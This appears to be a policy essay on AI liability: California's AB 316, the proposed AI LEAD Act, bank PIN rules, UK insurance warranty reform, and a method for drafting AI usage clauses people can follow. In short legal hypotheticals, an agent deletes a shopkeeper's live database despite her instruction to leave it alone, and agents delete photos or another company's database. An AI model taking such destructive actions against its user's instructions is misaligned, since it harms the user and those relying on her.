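The case for the bill is that an AI system's choices may be hard to trace to any human decision. An analysis for the California Legislature gives the examples of a system that misdiagnoses a patient and one that generates a defamatory statement. In both, the company might argue that it was not responsible because the system acted independently. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, while the technology lobby group TechNet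 and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The Assembly gave its final approval by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*.

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but it does not stop a provider from relying on a user's technical breach of its policy. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*, about other people's fault. If a medical system misses a tumour, its maker can no longer blame the system's independence, but it can still argue that the radiologist should have checked. The law may even lead companies to blame users more often, because they can no longer blame the system.

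AB 316 also applies to users. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to leave her live database alone, and it deletes customers' records anyway. If a customer sues her, she cannot argue that the agent acted by itself. She can still argue that she took reasonable care, and her written instruction would be good evidence of that. A user who gave the agent full access and no instructions would be in a much weaker position.

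### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would go much further. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue AI developers in federal court under rules modelled on product liability. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025.

It would ban terms that waive any right, rule out any court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system, and would make such terms unenforceable. OpenAI's arbitration clause and its ban on class actions could both become unenforceable. A $240 cap on liability for a million-dollar injury would almost certainly be unreasonable, though a developer could still defend a higher cap.

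The bill would also make a developer liable for a system that is unreasonably dangerous when someone uses or misuses it "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to a user under 18. The bill covers more kinds of loss than the EU directive.

| What goes wrong | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| A beam breaks someone's leg | Covered | Covered |
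| An agent deletes family photos that have no backup | Covered | Probably covered |
| An agent buys the wrong $900 television | Not covered | Covered, as financial injury |
| A chatbot falsely accuses someone of embezzlement | Not covered | Covered, as reputational injury |
| An agent deletes a company's database | Not covered | Covered as harm, but the list of who may sue names individuals, not companies |

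Even if a law covers a loss, the claimant would still have to prove carelessness, a broken promise about the product or a dangerous defect, and show that it caused the harm.

In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. The Senate Judiciary Committee published endorsements of the bill from the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center. Trial lawyers have an interest in a new right to sue, but their argument that people harmed by AI should have the same access to a jury as people hurt by other products is reasonable.

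Critics have a good point about the bill's timing. It would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that this raises due process and fairness concerns. A developer that set its prices on the assumption that a cap would hold could not raise them retroactively. The bill also defines AI very broadly, including software that uses "statistical or symbolic models" to make predictions or recommendations, which could cover a good deal of ordinary business software.

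The bill contains no rule on how an injured user's carelessness affects the claim. It would override state law only where the two conflict, so state rules on comparative fault might well survive. A developer could then lose its liability cap and arbitration clause but still ask the jury to put 55 per cent of the blame on a builder in Florida. If the jury agreed, he would recover nothing. North Carolina courts would have to decide whether the state's bar on claims by users who ignored instructions conflicts with the federal rule on foreseeable misuse.

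A user could even become a defendant, because the bill's definition of a "deployer" includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. A deployer who intentionally misuses a system contrary to its "intended use", and causes harm by doing so, would be liable as if they had developed it. That is sensible for someone who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud. But if the developer's terms had limited the chatbot to entertainment, the passer-by's lawyers could argue that the builder intentionally misused it by choosing to use it for a real roof.

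In that suit, the developer could benefit from having defined the product's intended use narrowly. Under the bill, a court infers the intended use from the product's target market and distribution only if the developer has not specified one. A company could therefore advertise a research assistant to builders but describe it as entertainment in its terms. The senators could fix this by letting courts consider the advertising in every case.

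As of 30 August 2026 the bill had not moved beyond its introduction, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

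## Bank PIN rules, insurance warranties and drafting a rule people can follow

The AI LEAD Act would strike out some unfair terms but would not show providers how to write better ones. Banks and insurers have worked on this problem for longer than AI companies, and both have refused to pay customers who broke a small rule. Researchers have measured how many people break banks' PIN rules, and the British Parliament has changed the legal effect of breaking an insurer's rule.

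### What people do with their PINs

Under EU rules from 2007, a bank had to refund a victim of card fraud unless the customer had shown "gross negligence" about the security rules in the contract. In *Are Payment Card Contracts Unfair?*, presented in 2016, Murdoch, Becker and colleagues tested whether British customers could follow those rules and whether they did. The researchers paid adults £1.50 each to complete a five-minute online questionnaire and received 241 valid responses.

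The 241 participants had 2.5 payment cards each on average and used about half of their PINs once a month or less. Of these participants, 42.5 per cent had shared a four-digit PIN, usually with a partner or relative; 32.9 per cent had written one down; and 22.9 per cent used a card PIN for something else, such as unlocking a phone.

Not all of this broke the rules. Some banks let customers write a PIN down in disguise, and the participants who stored one on their phone typically disguised it as a phone number. The participants were younger and better educated than most bank customers. The consumer group Which? polled 1,045 people and found that only about one in ten wrote down their PIN or shared it, according to Finextra's *Millions of Brits risking fraud by writing down PINs*. The true rate is uncertain, but even one in ten would be millions of people.

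Some customers could not have followed all the advice they received. HSBC required them to keep their security details unique to their HSBC accounts, while the banks' trade association had recommended changing all their PINs to match the PIN of one card. HSBC also banned writing a PIN down in a way that someone else could understand, but did not specify whether this meant recognising the number or knowing which card it belonged to.

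The same research group examined 30 banks in 25 countries for *International Comparison of Bank Fraud Reimbursement* (Becker, Hutchings and colleagues, 2016). They found that one Singapore bank told customers in one place not to keep their card and PIN together, and in another not to record the PIN at all. They also showed extracts from real bank terms to 151 people in Germany, Britain and the United States, and only 35 per cent fully understood them.

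### Inferring a breach that nobody saw

A bank cannot see whether a customer keeps a PIN on a slip of paper, so whoever settles a dispute over a stolen card has to infer it. In one British case that Murdoch and colleagues describe, a thief used a stolen debit card with the correct PIN. The customer denied writing the PIN down, but had not used the card that day, so the thief was unlikely to have watched them type it. The ombudsman service concluded that the customer had most likely kept the PIN with the card, and the customer had to bear the loss.

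The survey gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. Among the 79 people who had written down a PIN, 10 per cent kept it in their wallet and 1 per cent wrote it on the card, which is at most nine of the 241 participants, or just under 4 per cent. An earlier study that Murdoch and colleagues cite estimated that a thief could guess a PIN for about one stolen wallet in 11, because people choose easy numbers and reuse them. On these figures, a thief is more than twice as likely to guess the PIN as to find it in the wallet.

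The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups and some people may not admit to keeping a PIN in their wallet. A bank could also call an easily guessed PIN careless, but that would be a different breach from the one that cost the customer money.

Becker and colleagues say it is unfair to make customers prove that they followed rules that many people break. In a New Zealand case, the bank had to prove the breach instead (Banking Ombudsman Scheme, *Bank failed to prove lack of reasonable care when entering PIN*, 2020). A thief apparently watched a man pay with one card, stole his wallet, correctly guessed that another card had the same PIN and spent $30,000. The bank refused to compensate the man because it believed he had disclosed his PIN, but it could not prove that he had been careless.

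### The American limit on blame

In the United States, a customer's carelessness does not affect how much they owe for unauthorized debit card payments and other electronic transfers. Under the federal regulation *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR), customers who report a lost card within two business days of discovering the loss owe at most $50. If they report it later, the limit rises to $500. A customer who does not report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it can owe everything the thief takes after those 60 days and before the report.

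A customer's negligence cannot raise these limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card, according to the official commentary from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator (*Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*). A bank cannot raise them by contract either.

The customer's remaining duty is to report promptly, and a customer who reports late is liable only for what the delay allowed the thief to take. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives an example. A thief steals a card on Monday and the customer finds out that day. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the customer calls the bank on Friday, two days after the deadline. The customer owes $50 of Tuesday's loss and $450 of Thursday's, which together reach the $500 limit.

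The bank can charge the customer for Thursday's transfer only because it freezes an account as soon as a customer reports a theft. If freezing had taken three days, a call on Wednesday would not have stopped the transfer, and the customer would have owed only $50. The bank has to prove that the call would have stopped it.

Reporting a lost card is also much easier than remembering four PINs. It takes one phone call, the bank can record the time, and the rule gives customers longer if they were in hospital or on an extended trip. Banks can still refuse to refund dishonest customers by showing that the customer made or authorised the payment.

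### Insurance warranties

An insurance warranty is a promise by the policyholder, such as to keep a certain lock on the windows. Until Parliament changed the law in 2015, any breach released the insurer from all liability from then on. According to the *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015), this applied even if the policyholder had already fixed the breach or the promise had nothing to do with the kind of loss that occurred.

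In *De Hahn v Hartley*, an old shipping case described in the legal database i-law, the owner had warranted that the ship would sail with at least 50 crew, but it left port with fewer. The owner soon made up the shortfall, and the ship was lost later, but the insurer still did not have to pay.

According to i-law, the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, objected that insurers could escape liability because of "technical breaches that have nothing to do with the loss". It proposed that insurers pay policyholders who could prove that the breach had not contributed to the loss. By 2014, it and the Scottish Law Commission had rejected that test in favour of an alternative. According to their report *Insurance Contract Law* (2014), the government left the alternative out of its first bill because it was too controversial. Parliament later enacted a version of it.

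That version is section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015*. It applies to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. An insurer cannot rely on a breach of such a term if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. The government's notes on the Act give the example of a flood in a house without the required window lock. The missing lock could not have made the flood more likely, so the insurer should pay.

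Section 10 abolished the old rule that a breach ends the insurer's liability for good. A breach now suspends cover only until the policyholder fixes the problem. On the facts of *De Hahn v Hartley*, the insurer would probably have to pay today.

Section 11 gives policyholders less protection than it may seem to. They have to prove that the breach could not have made the loss more likely, and the insurer does not have to show that the breach caused the loss. Suppose a burglar gets in through the roof while a window lock is missing. The owner could argue that the lock made no difference, and the insurer could reply that poor locks attract burglars. The section also does not apply to terms that define the risk as a whole, such as a ban on using a car commercially.

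The table shows how the three approaches would apply to the builder who asked a chatbot about a beam if his claim against the provider were an insurance claim or a disputed card payment.

| Approach | If he lent his brother his login | If he skipped the engineer's check |
|---|---|---|
| Old warranty law | He gets nothing | He gets nothing |
| Section 11 | He keeps his claim if he shows the login was irrelevant | He probably gets nothing |
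| US rule on late reports | He keeps his claim unless the provider proves the login mattered | He loses what the provider proves a check would have prevented |

### A drafting method for AI policies

These two fields suggest a method for drafting AI usage policies. The PIN researchers and Parliament weren't writing about AI, but people who study AI contracts have proposed some of the same steps. The aim is a followable rule, meaning one that most intended users can and do keep in ordinary use, as shown by measurement.

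The drafter first states the intended use as the advertising describes it. The chatbot contracts that Pandit and colleagues read did not do this. The drafter can then check whether a person using the product as described would break any of the rules. Klyman gives an example of a rule that might fail this check. Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model banned uses related to operating heavy machinery that risked death or injury, without defining heavy machinery. A company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands could plausibly have been in breach.

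The provider then measures how many ordinary users follow each rule. Murdoch and colleagues similarly argued that regulators should call a bank security method strong only if real people can use it in their normal lives. They went further in a submission to the European Banking Authority, asking that banks be allowed to pass fraud losses to customers only if customers could use the security method without undue effort (Bentham's Gaze, *Are Payment Card Contracts Unfair?*, 2016). For chatbots, Pandit and colleagues want consumer authorities to investigate how far users can fulfil the duties in the terms.

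If most people break a rule, the drafter should drop or redesign it. In the PIN survey, a ban on writing a PIN down anywhere would have put a third of the participants in breach, but a narrower ban on keeping it in the wallet or on the card would have caught fewer than 4 per cent. The narrower ban also targets the most dangerous habit. The provider can still recommend the stricter precaution, as long as ignoring it does not reduce anyone's compensation.

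Klyman suggests developers weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each ban they include, and observes that many simply reuse another organisation's policy. He also quotes a rule that looks possible to follow. In 2024 AI21 Labs banned its customers from posting its models' text without human intervention on public sites where more than 100 people might see it. A customer can tell whether a person approved a post, although nobody seems to have published how many customers complied.

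Users also need the means to comply. Danske Bank in Denmark told customers to memorise their PINs but offered those who could not a free "PIN memoriser" for recording the number in disguise. A chatbot might similarly link to the passage that supports an answer, so that users can check it. This follows from Pandit and colleagues' recommendation that providers not impose duties that consumers are not equipped to fulfil.

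A breach should count only if it contributed to the harm. The American rule on late reports is a better model for this than section 11 because it puts the burden of proof on the bank, which wrote the contract and keeps the records. An AI provider is in the same position, and is also better able to compare the user with thousands of others.

The provider should bear the risks that only it can control. Becker and colleagues found it odd that the Singapore bank's contract banned PINs made of consecutive digits, because cash machines can refuse such numbers. A rule against uploading certain kinds of files to a chatbot is equally odd if the software could block them. Pandit and colleagues recommend that providers tell consumers how much control they have over outputs, which would make it easier to decide who should bear which risks.

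### Redrafting a verify clause

A typical clause might read, "You must verify all output before relying on it." Suppose a provider with this clause advertises its chatbot to builders as a planning tool.

The provider recruits 400 builders and asks each to plan a small extension with the chatbot and order the timber. The researchers plant a wrong load figure among about 20 answers. Each builder gets $150, can pay an engineer $60 to check a figure, and keeps whatever is left. This gives the builders a reason to skip the check, as they would have at work. Nobody tells them that the test is about checking.

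Only eight of the 400 builders verify everything, so the provider narrows the rule to load figures, the answers most likely to get somebody hurt. In a second test with 400 new builders, 212 consult the engineer before ordering. Many of the others forget, or don't know what the engineer will need. The provider then adds a mark beside every load figure, and a button that sends the engineer the figure with the assumed span, spacing and timber grade. It tests the rule again with another 400 builders.

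| Rule | Builders who kept it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verify all output | 8 of 400 | 2% |
| Have an engineer check load figures | 212 of 400 | 53% |
| The same, with a mark and a button | 344 of 400 | 86% |

With 400 people, the margin of error on the last result is about 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 83 and 89 per cent. If the provider had decided in advance to require at least 80 per cent, the rule would pass. The threshold is a judgment, but it should be higher when breaking the rule has worse consequences for users.

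A rule that people follow can still be useless, so the provider should also count how often the check works. If the engineer spots the planted error for 327 of the 344 builders, the rule prevents about 82 per cent of the bad orders. If the engineer spots it for only 50, the provider needs a better check and should not rely on the rule to reduce anyone's compensation.

The provider can now write the clause:

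> You can use this assistant to plan building work. We mark every load figure it gives you. Before you build from a marked figure, ask a qualified engineer to confirm it. The button beside the figure sends the engineer the details. This check is meant to prevent collapses. If you skip it, we may seek to reduce your compensation only for harm that we prove the check would have prevented. We are responsible for load figures that we fail to mark. You do not have to repay us for what we owe to anyone else.

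The builder did not weaken his claim by lending his brother his login, because the clause doesn't mention logins. If he asked the engineer and the engineer missed the error, he followed the rule. If he didn't ask the engineer, the provider can still ask a jury to put part of the blame on him. The passer-by would keep her claim against the provider, which could not use an indemnity to recover its share from the builder.

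Tying the breach to one figure also stops the chance of a breach from growing with every figure the builder uses. A builder with an 86 per cent chance of checking each load figure has a 22 per cent chance of checking ten in a row (0.86¹⁰). Under a general duty to verify, the provider could cite any of the ten he had not checked, whereas the new clause limits it to the figure he used for the beam that failed.

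The new clause burdens the provider, which has to recognise load figures reliably and pays when it misses one. A chatbot that also answers questions about medicines and wiring would need similar rules for them. These burdens come from selling one product for so many purposes, and the provider can reduce them by narrowing the intended use in its advertising as well as its terms.

### Whether a causal test means more lawsuits

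Under a strict rule, a court need only ask whether the user broke it. Under a causal test, the parties must also argue about what would have happened without the breach, which may require expert witnesses. i-law's *The Law of Insurance Warranties* quotes the lawyer J. A. Park making a similar point in 1796. He thought it better to enforce warranties strictly in every case than to let a judge or jury decide which breaches mattered.

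British insurance law shows that a strict rule does not guarantee certainty. In 2012 and 2013 the research firm Mactavish interviewed businesses with an annual turnover of at least £50 million. Policyholders and insurers had disputed 45 per cent of the significant claims, and the disputes took almost three years on average. Breach of a warranty or condition was the third most common ground for dispute. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission say that courts had begun to reinterpret the law or the facts to avoid unjust results, which made outcomes hard to predict.

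Those figures do not show that a causal test would do better. Many of the disputes were about the size of the loss or what the policy covered, and the Commissions accept that defects in the law did not cause all of them. The 2015 reform also raised new questions. Gurses (2018) treats the classification of clauses as central to the discussion of section 11, because the section treats a term about one kind of loss differently from a term that defines the whole risk.

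An AI provider can avoid some of that argument by stating each rule's purpose, as the redrafted clause does. A court could then quickly dismiss a shared login or a missing disclosure, and hear experts only on breaches that might have mattered. The American card rule avoids most of the argument by setting fixed limits. That works for stolen money, which is easy to count, but a $50 limit on a user's responsibility would be harder to defend when the user's carelessness has injured someone else.

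### Whether lenient rules invite abuse

If customers lose at most $50, they have less reason to protect their PINs, and careful customers end up paying for careless ones through higher fees. Similarly, a builder who expects the AI provider to pay may stop consulting engineers, and the provider may raise its prices.

Murdoch and colleagues suggest that stronger protection could increase trust and the number of card payments enough to raise profits overall, but they did not measure this. In a survey by Becker and colleagues, 34 per cent of American and 28 per cent of British participants said they had experienced fraud on a card or account. With about 55 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not ask who had been careless.

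A better reply is that most people have reasons to be careful apart from the contract. The builder does not want a beam to land on him, and compensation months later would do little to make up for losing the use of a leg, so the size of the payment probably has little effect on whether he calls an engineer. The argument is weaker when the only loss is money, as when a software agent shops for the user, and in those cases it makes sense for the user to bear a small share of the loss.

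The method also does not protect people who set out to cause harm. Nearly all ordinary users already follow a ban on writing malware, so the rule would pass the compliance test. Someone who breaks it to attack a hospital has contributed to the harm, so the causal test would not excuse them.

### Whether providers could game the measurement

The two PIN surveys produced such different results that a bank could pick whichever one suited it. An AI provider has more ways to get the answer it wants. It could recruit careful people, tell them that the test is about checking, or offer a free check that would normally cost $60. It could also count opening a link as verification, or write a rule so vague that almost everyone follows it, such as "Think about whether the answer seems right", which would prevent very few accidents.

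Measuring how many errors the check catches would show that the empty rule doesn't work, because users who only think about a wrong load figure will seldom spot it. An outside tester could choose the participants, tasks and passing threshold before seeing any results. Murdoch and colleagues published their survey data for others to download, and providers could do the same after removing anything that identified participants. Providers could also compare the test results with their own logs. If 86 per cent of builders pressed the button in the test but only 20 per cent do in real use, the test was wrong or the rule has stopped working.

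A provider may still decide not to measure compliance, since a low result would help claimants. Requiring it to produce a recent test of the rule before using a breach against a user would change that incentive. A company that had never measured compliance would then be no better able to rely on a breach than one whose test found that nobody complied.

Competition alone may not reward a provider for doing this. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission heard from many insurers who did not use the excuses for not paying that the old law gave them. But buyers could not tell in advance which insurers would pay, so they chose on price, and the fairer insurers were vulnerable to cheaper rivals. A chatbot user who never reads the terms is even less likely to notice a fair verify clause. The Commissions proposed a minimum standard that applied by default. Businesses could agree to harsher terms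 if the insurer drew those terms to their attention, but consumers could not give up the protection.
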